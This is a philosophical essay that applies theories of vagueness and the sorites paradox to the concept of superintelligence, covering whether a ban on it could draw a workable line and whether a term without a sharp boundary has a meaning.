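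Gopnik's point about conflicting abilities raises a harder problem, because perhaps no system could rank first in every ability. One possible answer is that a single AI system can have many specialised parts. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so one instance could handle planning and another fast learning. Superintelligence might still turn out to be impossible, but a term can have a good meaning even if nobody can build the thing it describes, as with "perpetual motion machine". The impossibility would be a discovery about minds rather than a result of vagueness.

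Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need to locate a threshold. They want to discuss how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence, and for that it is enough that the two are far apart.

### No step to forbid

A reader commenting in Persuasion complains that warnings about superintelligence give world leaders nothing tangible to work with and asks where they can realistically draw a line. This complaint may rest on a sorites argument about policy, and the row of systems in AI development is much longer than 1,001. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as roughly the product of repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a distinct moment, but now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" (*How we think about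 safety and alignment*).

An opponent of a ban could argue as follows:

1. Today's best AI system is not superintelligent.
2. No single training step or release turns a system that isn't superintelligent into one that is.
3. A ban on superintelligence can forbid only a step that does this.
4. Therefore, the ban cannot forbid any step.

Premise 1 is true if the comparison is with professionals, who still beat the best system at most freelance jobs. Premise 2 is the tolerance principle again. Together, the premises imply that no amount of training will produce a superintelligence. An AI company that used this argument against a ban would also have to accept that it can never build the superintelligence it has promised its investors.

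Premise 2 is also doubtful when applied to releases, which form a sorites series only if companies keep the jumps between them small. One optimisation step changes a system very little, but a new release can change it a lot. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past three. If one release resembled system 300 and the next resembled system 990, the second might be superintelligent even though the first clearly wasn't.

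Premise 3 is false however small the steps are. Lawmakers often forbid something that makes no decisive difference by itself. Driving at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30. The survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* notes that a limit of 28 or 32 might save just as many lives, so the limit only has to be roughly right. A government could similarly stop development at system 600 without believing that system 601 would be superintelligent.

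The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case in 1990 that shows why someone may need to stop even when there is no particular step they should refuse. In Asgeirsson's retelling, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, a woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks and has settings from 0 to 1,000. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and she receives $10,000 each time she turns the device up by one. Every turn seems worth taking, but at 1,000 she would gladly give up the money to go back to 0.

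Quinn thinks she should choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman think she doesn't need an exact one. They call her goal of a relatively painless life a vague project, which allows her to stop anywhere within a fuzzy range as long as she does stop. Asgeirsson argues that her puzzle isn't a genuine sorites argument, but legislators who want to prevent superintelligence can still learn from it. They can justify halting at system 600 or 601 rather than carrying on to 1,000, even though they can't justify choosing one of those two over the other.

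Stopping somewhere is somewhat unfair. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott imagines a row of defendants who are identical except for how long each has waited, under a law that requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, but at some point a court must try one defendant and release the next. A halt at system 600 would likewise treat two AI companies differently if one had already built system 600 and the other was about to build 601.

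### Causal slippery slopes

The policy argument resembles a slippery-slope argument, because both proceed by small steps towards a bad result. Some slippery-slope arguments are sorites arguments, and Asgeirsson shows that these fail whichever solution to the paradox is right. Philosophers can reject one of the steps, reject the logic or accept the absurd conclusion, and none of these responses leaves a good reason to refuse the first step.

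Other slippery-slope arguments are predictions about causes. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as one decision materially raising the probability that other people will later make a worse one. Gun registration, for example, might lead to confiscation because the government would then know which houses to search. This argument doesn't depend on vagueness, because registration and confiscation are easy to tell apart. Volokh advises people to ask whether others are likely to draw a line between the two, rather than whether somebody could.

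Supporters of an early halt to AI development can make a causal argument of this kind. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. If he is right, each system in the row will help to build the next. If a government waits for system 700, the remaining 300 steps may then take less time than passing a law. This argument relies on evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly governments can act. It would be just as good if superintelligence had an exact boundary, because it doesn't rely on tolerance.

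Opponents of a ban can also make a sorites argument. Volokh observes that legal rules are often vague at the margins, and that few people object when a judge extends a rule slightly beyond earlier cases. After enough extensions, the rule may cover things that no judge would have included at the start. A ban on superintelligence might spread to ordinary software in this way, partly because its vagueness would give each judge some room to extend it.

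Some experimental evidence suggests that people slide like this. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a study by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, who asked participants whether a region had enough animal species to deserve protection as an area of outstanding natural beauty. Many participants who had said no changed their minds after learning that a region with a similar number of species had received the status. Participants could judge similarity unusually easily by comparing the numbers of species, so the effect may be weaker in political decisions.

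Unlike a sorites argument, a causal argument gets weaker as the row gets longer. In a sorites argument, if all thousand "if" premises were true, the conclusion would be certain. But if each of a thousand causal steps had a 99.9 percent chance of leading to the next, the chance of reaching the end of the row would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent.

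## Where does the sorites argument go wrong?

Most philosophers who study the sorites argument think it contains a mistake, because people routinely use words such as "heap" and "tall" without reaching absurd conclusions. They disagree about what the mistake is. In the row of 1,001 systems, hardly anyone would deny that system 0 falls short of superintelligence, so most attempted solutions place the mistake in the thousand "if" premises, or in the tolerance rule that covers them all.

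*Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) lists three questions that remain for anyone who calls the rule untrue. Does the row then contain a sharp boundary? Why can't anybody find the premise that fails, even with complete information about every system? Why did the rule look true? Each of the four best-known theories handles some of these questions better than others.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary. They think exactly one of the thousand premises is false, perhaps the one that leads from system 730 to system 731. In that case, system 731 is the first superintelligent system in the series. This view requires no change to ordinary logic. A borderline system either is superintelligent or isn't, and it is borderline only because nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen are the main modern defenders of this view.

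Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe, so they need strong reasons for it. Williamson's main reason is that classical logic is simpler and more successful than any replacement. He also argues that the obvious alternative, on which "system 750 is superintelligent" is neither true nor false, is contradictory. If the sentence isn't true, then system 750 isn't superintelligent. But if it isn't false, then it's not the case that system 750 isn't superintelligent, which contradicts the first conclusion.

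Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, objects that calling borderline sentences neither true nor false misdescribes them. When two competent people disagree about whether a man is bald, neither has to be wrong, but this description implies that both are. Wright thinks it's better to describe the matter as left open, which is compatible with either answer.

Wright also discusses an argument from Sorensen. Two identical people grow at the same rate, but one starts a moment before the other, so it seems that she must also finish growing tall a moment earlier. If so, there is a time when she is tall and her twin isn't, although their heights differ by less than a hair's breadth. By the same argument, if two copies of an AI system learned the same tasks one second apart, one would briefly be superintelligent while the other wasn't. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees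 an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. Since "has grown taller" is precise but "is tall" is vague, starting first doesn't guarantee becoming tall first.

Epistemicists must also explain why nobody can discover the boundary. Williamson's explanation uses the idea of a margin for error. A spectator in a stadium of 20,000 people who guesses that there are exactly 20,000 is right, but only by luck, since a crowd of 20,001 would have looked the same to him. To know something, he has to be safe from error in cases that he can't tell apart from the real one. For the row of systems, the principle is

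$$K\,S(n) \rightarrow S(n-1)$$

where $S(n)$ again means that system $n$ is superintelligent and $K$ means that somebody knows it. Now suppose somebody knew that the boundary fell between 730 and 731. She would know that system 731 is superintelligent, and by the principle system 730 would be superintelligent too. But she would also know that system 730 is not superintelligent, and nobody can know something false. So nobody can know where the boundary is.

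This works well for crowds because a crowd could easily have been bigger. But whether 731 wins are enough for superintelligence depends on what the word means, not on how many wins a system happens to have. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, notes that an ordinary margin for error can't explain why people don't know a necessary truth, such as the truth about whether 100 grains can make a heap.

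Williamson therefore applies the margin to the use of the word. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he gives the example of "Jack is bald". If people had used "bald" very slightly more strictly, the sentence might have been false with Jack's hair unchanged, and no speaker would have noticed the difference. Likewise, somebody who calls system 731 superintelligent may be right, but if other people had used the word a little more strictly, she would have made the same judgement and been wrong.

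Wright complains that this explains too little. If the boundary is between 730 and 731, systems 720 and 721 both fall short of superintelligence. Nobody seems able to know that either, yet a margin of one task doesn't rule out such knowledge. A defender could answer that the margin is wider, perhaps 50 tasks, so nobody can know that system 721 falls short unless system 771 does too. But Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that some inexact knowledge doesn't obey margin-for-error principles. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for the sake of argument that the sharp boundaries exist and still find Williamson's explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory.

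The most common objection is that nothing could have put the boundary there. Words get their meanings largely from how people use them, and Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, points out that nobody uses "heap" as if a single grain could matter. Likewise, nobody uses "superintelligent" as if one task, such as the Dutch lease, could matter. People who use the word don't even agree on which tasks to count, so their usage seems especially unlikely to set the boundary at 731.

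Williamson replies that use does determine meaning, but in a way too complicated for anyone, including his rivals, to calculate. If speakers lean equally towards calling a system superintelligent and denying it, he treats falsehood as the default, so the system is not superintelligent. Dorr doubts that this always works, because two slightly different lumps of rock might have an equal claim to the name "Kilimanjaro", and neither is the default.

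The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rule by which a word's use sets its boundaries seems impossible to discover, because the only way to check a proposed rule would be to see whether it gave the right boundaries. An epistemicist can accept this ignorance without contradiction. But he asks people to believe in an exact number of tasks that nobody chose or could ever confirm, mainly to keep a simple logic.

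### True wherever the line goes

Supervaluationists think that people never chose a boundary, and that for many sentences it makes no difference where they would have put it. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. He calls truth on every admissible precisification "super-truth".

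Suppose that there are only three admissible precisifications of "superintelligent", which require wins on at least 600, 750 or 900 of the 1,000 tasks.

| Sentence | Cut-off 600 | Cut-off 750 | Cut-off 900 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 500 is superintelligent | False | False | False | False |
| System 800 is superintelligent | True | True | False | Neither |
| System 950 is superintelligent | True | True | True | True |
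| System 599 is the last that is not superintelligent | True | False | False | Neither |
| System 749 is the last that is not superintelligent | False | True | False | Neither |
| System 899 is the last that is not superintelligent | False | False | True | Neither |
| Some system is the last that is not superintelligent | True | True | True | True |

The bottom row is surprising because it is true that some system is the last that isn't superintelligent, but not true of any particular system that it is the last. Every cut-off makes some system the last, but which one depends on the cut-off.

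The table also shows where the sorites argument goes wrong. The premise "if system 749 is not superintelligent, then neither is system 750" is false with the cut-off at 750 and true with the other two, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the steps from 599 to 600 and from 899 to 900. The tolerance rule, however, is false, because it fails at some step whichever cut-off is used.

The claim that a borderline system such as 800 is superintelligent is therefore neither true nor false. But "system 800 is superintelligent or it isn't" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. Real speakers would allow many more than three precisifications, and each would need a list of tasks as well as a number. System P, which did brilliantly on the mathematicians' list and badly on the hospital list, is borderline because it counts as superintelligent on some admissible lists but not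 on others.

Fine's best argument for super-truth concerns the logical links between vague sentences, which he calls penumbral connections. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is only indefinite. Similarly, in the row of systems, system 700 and system 701 may both be borderline, but "system 700 is superintelligent and system 701 is not" is false on every precisification, because system 701 wins at every task that system 700 wins at, plus one more.

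The main drawback of supervaluationism is that a sentence such as "some system is the last" can be true although no particular system makes it true. Epistemicists accept the same sentence, and critics suspect that supervaluationists are also committed to a sharp boundary. Supervaluationists answer that "it is true that some system is the last" differs from "there is some system of which it is true that it is the last". Only the second would amount to a sharp boundary, and they deny it.

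Fine compares this with ambiguity. If John went fishing on the riverbank and never visited his financial bank, "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both.

Supervaluationists defend their theory by its fit with what people find obvious about pink and red blobs. Graff replies that people find it just as obvious that if some system is the last, "which one?" has a correct answer, and she sees no reason to give that intuition less weight. Rosanna Keefe, who has defended the theory at length, concedes that such results are counterintuitive but thinks the theory still does better overall than its rivals.

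Graff also finds Fine's account of why tolerance looks true too thin. He suggests that people are misled because the point where the rule fails is arbitrary, as it is when one more straw breaks a camel's back. But nobody believes that one more straw never breaks a camel's back. Graff adds that if she keeps tugging your ear, you will eventually get angry, and it may be arbitrary which tug does it, but that doesn't tempt anyone to think that you will stay calm forever. (By 2017 Fine had himself proposed a different approach to vagueness.)

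### A thousand small losses

Degree theorists deny that every claim must be either completely true or completely false. Goguen and Zadeh suggested measuring truth on a scale from 0 to 1, so that "John is bald" becomes truer as John loses his hair. The simplest way to apply this to the row is to say that the claim "system $n$ is superintelligent" is true to degree $n/1000$. The claim is then completely false for system 0, half true for system 500, and completely true for system 1,000.

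The sorites argument is easiest to follow here in its downward form, with premises such as "if system $n$ is superintelligent, then so is system $n-1$". In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is completely true unless its second part is less true than its first, in which case it loses the difference:

$$|A \rightarrow B| = \min(1,\ 1 - |A| + |B|)$$

The bars stand for degree of truth. For every premise in the row,

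$$|S(n) \rightarrow S(n-1)| = 1 - \frac{n}{1000} + \frac{n-1}{1000} = 0.999$$

No premise is false, and each is close enough to true that people could easily accept it. But $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$" guarantee only that $|B|$ is at least $|A| + |A \rightarrow B| - 1$, so each step can lower the degree of truth by 0.001. It starts at 1 for system 1000 and falls to 0.999 for system 999, 0.5 for system 500 and 0 for system 0.

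The mistake lies in either the premises or the logic, depending on how we define a valid argument. If an argument is valid whenever completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, this one is valid, but its premises aren't completely true. Kenton Machina proposed a stricter test, which requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. The argument fails that test because every premise has a degree of truth of at least 0.999, while the conclusion has a degree of 0.

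The degree theorists' diagnosis is attractive because it allows people to be nearly right about every premise. Graff objects that degree theorists haven't explained what a degree of truth is. Until they do, we have no particular reason to expect people to mistake a degree of 0.999 for a degree of 1.

Another problem is that nobody can say why "system 731 is superintelligent" should be true to degree 0.731 and not 0.74. The formula $n/1000$ is also too simple, since it makes system 3 slightly superintelligent for being good at three tasks. A better assignment might stay at 0 up to system 600 and then rise steadily to 1 at system 900. The loss at each of those 300 steps would be about 0.0033, and the losses would still add up to 1. But somebody would have to choose 600, 900 and the shape of the rise.

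Some degree theorists reply that the numbers are only a model. Nicholas Smith allows several equally acceptable assignments of numbers, so no single figure has to be the correct one, but this brings his view closer to supervaluationism. A single scale also has to rank any two systems against each other, even when one is better at mathematics and the other at negotiation.

Fine's blob is a problem for any theory that calculates the truth of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts alone. On the usual rules, "not $A$" has degree $1 - |A|$, and "$A$ and $B$" has the lower of the degrees of $A$ and $B$. "System 500 is superintelligent and system 501 is not" then has a degree of $\min(0.5,\ 0.499) = 0.499$. This makes the sentence nearly half true, although the weaker system can't qualify when the stronger one doesn't. The contradiction "System 500 is superintelligent and it is not superintelligent"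 has a degree of exactly 0.5.

Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by rejecting the rule for "and". Her degrees of truth, which she calls verities, combine like probabilities, so the degree of a compound sentence depends on how its parts are related as well as on how true each one is. Both of the sentences about system 500 then get 0. The diagnosis of the sorites still holds, because a conclusion can fall short of complete truth by as much as the sum of the premises' shortfalls, and a thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1. But she has to accept that "system 500 is superintelligent or it isn't" is completely true although each half is only half true, and supervaluationists face much the same objection.

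### A line that moves

Contextualists answer Graff's question about why the tolerance rule looks true by saying that people can never find a case where it fails. On their view, the boundary of a vague word depends on the context, and looking at two neighbouring cases changes the context so that both fall on the same side.

Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, illustrates this with an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another. Someone gives the collector a canvas that shades gradually from red to orange. If she cuts it in half without thinking and hangs one half in each room, she can truly say that one room has only red pigments and the other only orange. But if she studies the canvas for the right place to cut, the colours on each side of any proposed cut will look too similar to separate.

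Graff concludes that when a similarity is salient, meaning that people are attending to it, a vague word must apply to both things or to neither. A regulator who compares systems 730 and 731 side by side will therefore give them the same verdict. If she moves on to systems 800 and 801, she will give those two the same verdict as well, but the boundary may now lie between 730 and 731, which she is no longer considering. Each "if" premise is true while she considers it, but the thousand premises are never all true at once. The tolerance rule is therefore always false, although nobody can point to the place where it fails.

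On this account, a borderline system is one that people can count as superintelligent on one occasion and not on another. Graff traces the variation to people's interests. She analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than is typical", and whether a difference is significant depends on what someone wants to do. A few spilled coffee grains make no significant difference to a person making breakfast, but they might to someone trying to tip a finely balanced scale. The analysis fits "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence fairly well. How much better than humans an AI must be to "greatly exceed" them could depend on whether the speaker is hiring a translator or worrying about losing control of the world.

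Hans Kamp proposed an earlier theory of this kind in 1981. He treated each "if" premise as true in its own context, because accepting its first half changes the context in which people judge its second half. To stop the argument, he had to let a general rule be false even though all its instances are true, which is a severe change to ordinary logic. Graff avoids that change by keeping a sharp boundary at each moment. Her view is therefore also a kind of epistemicism, in which nobody can find the boundary because it keeps moving.

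In Diana Raffman's 1994 version, someone walks along the row and must judge every system. They may answer "not superintelligent" up to system 730 and switch at system 731. Raffman hypothesizes that when they switch, they also become disposed to call system 730 and several earlier systems superintelligent, although they denied it seconds before. They therefore change their verdict without ever judging two neighbouring systems differently at the same time.

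Critics reply that this is psychology and that the sorites argument doesn't need a speaker. Its premises would seem just as true if nobody were looking at the 1,001 systems. Raffman's defenders can point out that a sorites series needs neighbours that people find barely different, so setting up the argument already involves some psychology.

Jason Stanley raised a more technical objection. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", the word "now" has to refer to the same time for both people. One can state the sorites argument the same way, as "if that system is superintelligent, then that one is too, and then that one is", which seems to prevent the context from shifting partway through. Raffman replied that the standard for "big" shifts easily in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea".

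Raffman has since moved to a different theory. In a 2014 book, she argues that a vague word has many permissible stopping places even in a single context. For ballerinas, "old" might stop applying at 33, 32 or 31.5. Each choice is arbitrary, and a speaker who stops at one isn't correcting a speaker who stops at another. On this view, the sorites argument fails because every way of applying the word stops somewhere.

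### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The three cut-offs in the supervaluationist table divide the row into systems that are clearly not superintelligent (0 to 599), borderline systems (600 to 899), and systems that are clearly superintelligent (900 to 1,000). Supervaluationism was meant to avoid a sharp boundary, but this division has two, at 600 and 900. It is hard to believe that one more task turns a system that is clearly not superintelligent into a borderline case.

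Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. The words "borderline" and "clearly" are also vague, so somebody could run a new sorites argument on "clearly not superintelligent". Fine gives the example of Herbert, who is borderline bald. His friend James has slightly fewer hairs, so James may be on the border between borderline bald and clearly bald.

The problem is serious for supervaluationists, because they define truth by the admissible precisifications and "admissible" is vague. A cut-off of 600 may be admissible and one of 100 certainly isn't, but 580 is doubtful. Fine responds by allowing different sets of admissible cut-offs, then different sets of those sets, and so on. He admits that people lack intuitions beyond the second or third level. If the hierarchy stops somewhere, a precise boundary appears at the top. If it never stops, "true" is itself vague, and Williamson argues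 that super-truth then lacks properties people expect truth to have.

Degree theorists avoid the two boundaries if truth rises smoothly, but they still have to say where it rises above 0 and where it reaches 1. On the assignment where it rises between systems 600 and 900, "system 600 is superintelligent" is completely false and "system 601 is superintelligent" is true to a very small degree. Smith regards this as a separate problem from vagueness. He also allows several acceptable assignments, which helps because they put the end points in different places, but someone can still ask which assignments are acceptable.

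Epistemicists have the least trouble with higher-order vagueness, because they already accept one unknowable boundary and have little reason to object to more. If a system is "clearly superintelligent" when people can know that it is superintelligent, they may be unable to know whether it is clearly superintelligent. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, counts it in his theory's favour that his explanation of ignorance predicts higher-order vagueness. Suppose again that the boundary is at system 731 and the margin for error is 50 tasks. Then nobody can know of any system before 781 that it is superintelligent. If knowing that one knows this requires the same margin again, nobody can have that knowledge before system 831. The clear cases therefore have a sharp boundary too, and it is just as unknowable as the first.

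Contextualists can reuse their account of tolerance. Somebody comparing two neighbouring systems finds it as hard to call one clearly superintelligent and the other borderline as to call one superintelligent and the other not. Graff defines vagueness by the appearance that a word draws no boundary of any kind between things that are similar enough, rather than by borderline cases. Her theory explains that appearance for "clearly" as well as for "superintelligent", but it needs a second moving boundary to do so.

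### The two ends of the row

The four theories differ only about systems in the middle of the row. System 0 is not superintelligent and system 1,000 is, whether the boundary is hidden, undecided, gradual or shifting. Philosophers who hold that vague words are empty or incoherent do reject such clear cases, but none of the four theories implies their view.

The theories also agree that tolerance can't justify moving from one end of the series to the other. Suppose an opponent of a ban argues that no single step produces a superintelligence. A degree theorist would partly support him, because each such premise is 99.9 percent true, and so would a contextualist, because the premise is true of whichever step he is examining. But neither would accept the conclusion that system 1,000 isn't superintelligent.

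## Does a word without a sharp boundary have a meaning?

A critic who thinks that vagueness makes "superintelligence" meaningless needs an argument like this one:

1. A word has a meaning only if it settles, for every possible case, whether it applies.
2. "Superintelligent" doesn't settle cases in the middle of the row, such as system 750.
3. Therefore, "superintelligent" has no meaning.

The argument is valid, and most philosophers would accept premise 2, though epistemicists wouldn't, because they think the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Premise 1 is the doubtful one. Several famous philosophers have held something close to it, but they drew different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

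| Charge against a word | What follows for "system 1,000 is superintelligent" | An expression with this defect |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | The sentence expresses nothing | "Blorp" |
| Incoherent | The word's own rules lead to a contradiction | "Square triangle" |
| Empty | The sentence is false, because nothing qualifies | "Perpetual motion machine" |
| Unfit for logic | The sentence may be useful, but strict logical laws don't cover it | "Heap", according to Russell |

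Of these charges, only meaninglessness would support the critic's conclusion. Two of the others, that the word applies to nothing and that its rules contradict each other, count against meaninglessness. "Perpetual motion machine" applies to nothing but still has a meaning, and a word with contradictory rules must have rules for its use.

### Frege and Russell

Gottlob Frege came closest to holding premise 1. In *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903), he required the definition of a concept to determine, for every object, whether the object falls under it. He compared a concept to an area on a plane. An area whose edge faded into the background, he wrote, "would not really be an area at all", and a concept without a sharp boundary is likewise not a concept. He doubted that the question "Are we still Christians?" has a sense if it is indeterminate who counts as a Christian.

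Frege required a concept to have a sharp boundary, but he didn't require people to be able to work out which side of it every case falls on. He would have objected that nobody has given "superintelligence" such a boundary, but he would not have minded the lack of a test for it.

Frege was writing about mathematics. His opponents defined a symbol for the positive integers, proved theorems with it, and later extended the definition to zero and the negative numbers. He complained that this "piecemeal" method could leave some cases undecided and decide others twice. That is a good reason to demand precision in a proof, but it doesn't show that calling a neighbour a Christian expresses nothing.

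In *Wang's Paradox*, Wright (2007) thinks Frege mistook vague words for half-finished definitions. He tests this idea on "dommal", a word Williamson invented. Every dog is a dommal, nothing that isn't a mammal is a dommal, and the definition doesn't cover other mammals. Someone who understands the word will decline to say whether a cat is a dommal. But people give hesitant and conflicting verdicts on borderline baldness, change their minds, and don't accuse each other of misunderstanding "bald". The gap in "dommal" also has exact edges, since it contains every mammal except dogs, whereas nobody can say exactly where the borderline cases of "bald" begin.

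"Superintelligent" is unclear in two ways. Bostrom never specified whether the humans in his comparison may use AI tools, though one more sentence would settle that. But "greatly exceeds" is vague in the way "bald" is, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Bertrand Russell thought that all language was vague. In *Vagueness* (1923), he begins with "red" and "bald" but goes on to "metre", which scientists then defined as the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris. The marks have a width, and nobody can measure the rod's temperature perfectly, so even the metre isn't quite precise. Names are vague too. Birth is gradual, and nobody can say exactly when the name "Ebenezer Wilkes Smith" starts to apply to a baby. Russell concluded that traditional logic applies only to "an imagined celestial existence".

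Yet Russell called it a great mistake to suppose that vague knowledge must be false. Someone who believes that a man is tall is more likely to be right than someone who believes that his height is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in. The precise belief is more useful if it is true, just as it is more useful to know exactly which glass of water contains typhoid. A meaningless belief couldn't be more likely to be true than a precise one, so Russell must have thought that vague words have meanings.

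According to *Russell and Vagueness*, Russell's critics mainly complain that he declares all language vague and that he confuses vagueness with generality. His example of the tall man invites the second complaint, because "between 6 and 7 feet" is also a safer guess than "between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in", even though it is precise. The first complaint does little to support premise 1, which would be almost as hard to accept if most words, rather than all, were vague.

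Philosophers gradually lost interest in ridding language of vagueness. Wright (1976) reported in *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* that they no longer regarded the vagueness of ordinary words as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine still thought in 1981 that vague terms were worth giving up for the sake of a simple logic.

### Incoherent or empty

Michael Dummett revived Frege's suspicion in an influential paper, *Wang's Paradox* (1975). He starts from a version of the sorites argument: 0 is small, and if a number is small then so is the next one, so every number is small. He concludes that the rules for using some vague words contradict each other.

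His argument is about words that people apply just by looking. Suppose a clock's minute hand jumps 0.1 degrees every second, and a viewer can't notice a shift of less than 0.4 degrees. After three seconds the hand still seems to her to be where it started, and after four she can see that it has moved. But its positions at three and four seconds look the same to her. Two things can therefore each look the same as a third without looking the same as each other.

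The same is true of colours. If people can tell whether something is red just by looking, they must give the same answer for any two things that look alike. In a long row of patches that shade gradually from red to blue, every patch looks like its neighbour. Anyone who calls the first patch red and applies this rule to each patch in turn will end up calling a blue patch red.

Dummett applies this conclusion only to observational words, and "superintelligent" isn't one, because nobody can tell by looking at an AI system whether it is superintelligent. Testers have to count its wins, and by counting they can easily distinguish system 730 from system 731. Dummett's argument wouldn't apply even to "red" if people applied the word by checking things against a colour chart.

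Wright shows that a related problem affects every vague word. Imagine soldiers marching past in order of height, shortest first. If "short" has no sharp boundary, it seems that no short soldier comes directly before one who isn't short. The same claim about the row of AI systems is

$$\neg \exists n\,\bigl(\neg S(n) \wedge S(n+1)\bigr)$$

which means that no system falls short of superintelligence while the next one qualifies. Starting from system 1,000, this leads down the row to the same contradiction as tolerance does. The steps require only very basic logic, so it is hard to blame the reasoning.

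The way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that this formula defines vagueness. None of the four theories of vagueness counts it as completely true. "Superintelligent" would be incoherent only if people had to accept the formula to understand the word, and philosophers who reject the corresponding claim about "short" still seem to understand "short." Dummett also explains that people would get by even if he were right, because nobody applies the rule enough times to reach the contradiction. Drivers, for example, could still stop at red lights even if "red" were incoherent.

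Peter Unger argues in *Why There Are No People* that a word with incoherent rules applies to nothing. He invents the word "nacknick" as an example. A teacher points at an oddly shaped object and calls it a nacknick. The teacher adds that anything only minutely different in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, and that many objects with very different shapes are not. Under these rules, a billion tiny changes in shape lead from the first object to one that both is and isn't a nacknick. Nothing can be both, so Unger concludes that there are no nacknicks. He argues that "person" works the same way, so there are no people either.

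If he is right, no machine could be superintelligent. His argument would also mean that there are no humans, which is a bigger problem for Bostrom's definition because the definition compares machines with humans.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nacknick" to ordinary words. The teacher created the contradiction by giving tolerance as an explicit instruction. Unger thinks children learn the same rule implicitly when they learn words like "person". But children mostly learn such words from examples and corrections, which are just as compatible with the word ceasing to apply at some point. Bostrom's definition has no clause saying that any system slightly weaker than a superintelligence is also a superintelligence.

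Unger admits that his conclusion is paradoxical, since if there are no people, nobody has stated or understood his argument. He takes this as a sign that people need new concepts. Grim, in *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments*, reports that Samuel Wheeler used similar arguments against stones and tables, and that even philosophers who accepted these conclusions expected to avoid sorites arguments fairly easily. Grim is less confident that they can be avoided. Wheeler later turned to hidden boundaries as a solution in *Innocuous Epistemicism* (2014).

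### What premise 1 would rule out

Premise 1 implies that nearly every word is meaningless, including the words that state it. "Meaning" has borderline cases too, since it's unclear whether "um" or a cheer has a meaning. So if premise 1 is true, it is meaningless, and nobody has any reason to accept it. Unger can accept a result like this, but a critic who objects only to "superintelligence" still wants words such as "war", "child" and "intelligent" to have meanings.

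She could make the weaker claim that "superintelligence" has too many borderline cases to be worth using. This is more plausible, and it may be right for some purposes. But how many are too many is a matter of degree, so she could not support the claim just by pointing out that the word has no sharp boundary. She would have to show how often people meet borderline cases and what goes wrong when they do.

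Vague words also carry information. Suppose a reliable engineer says that her company has built one of the 1,001 systems in the row and that it is superintelligent. A listener who knows that the admissible cut-offs run from about 600 to 900 can rule out roughly the first 600 systems, which would be impossible if the word were meaningless.

Speakers agree about many cases as well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a car is clearly a vehicle, though people disagree about elevators. People who argue about whether the best AI systems of 2026 are superintelligent agree that a pocket calculator isn't.

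"Superintelligent" is less well tested than "vehicle", because a child can point to a car but all the clear cases of superintelligence are imaginary. Speakers have had no practice in agreeing about real cases, and they may agree less than they expect when such systems arrive. This doesn't make the word meaningless, since people understand "giant" without ever having met one.

### Untrue but close enough

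Some philosophers accept part of Frege's view without asking anyone to talk differently. Braun and Sider (2007) give the most persuasive version in *Vague, So Untrue*. They think a vague word has too many candidate meanings. Nothing in the way people use "superintelligent" selects a cut-off of 700 over one of 701, so a sentence containing the word has many equally good interpretations. Braun and Sider hold that a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false. Vague sentences are therefore neither true nor false, even when they describe clear cases, as "snow is white" and "a man with no hairs on his head is bald" do.

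But they don't want people to stop saying these things. They call a sentence "approximately true" if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise. Speakers usually ignore the vagueness of such a sentence, which is harmless because the differences between its interpretations don't matter to anyone. In this technical sense, the claim that a jar holds 256,291 pennies isn't approximately true if the jar holds 256,292, even though the claim is very close.

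On this view, "system 1,000 is superintelligent" is approximately true, but "system 750 is superintelligent" is not, because it is true on some cut-offs and false on others. A speaker therefore can't defend the second sentence by ignoring its vagueness. "Claude Fable 5.2 is not superintelligent" is approximately true if the comparison is with hired professionals. If a comparison with ordinary adults is also legitimate, the speaker should first say which comparison she means.

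Supervaluationists use nearly the same formal apparatus, but they count a sentence as true if it is true on every precisification. They must therefore accept that "some system is the last that isn't superintelligent" is true. Braun and Sider call that sentence only approximately true, and say people are right not to assert it because doing so draws attention to its vagueness and leads people to ask "which one?" Their view lets them keep the ordinary idea that "some system is the last" is true only if there is a particular system that is the last, but it also implies that almost nothing anyone says is true.

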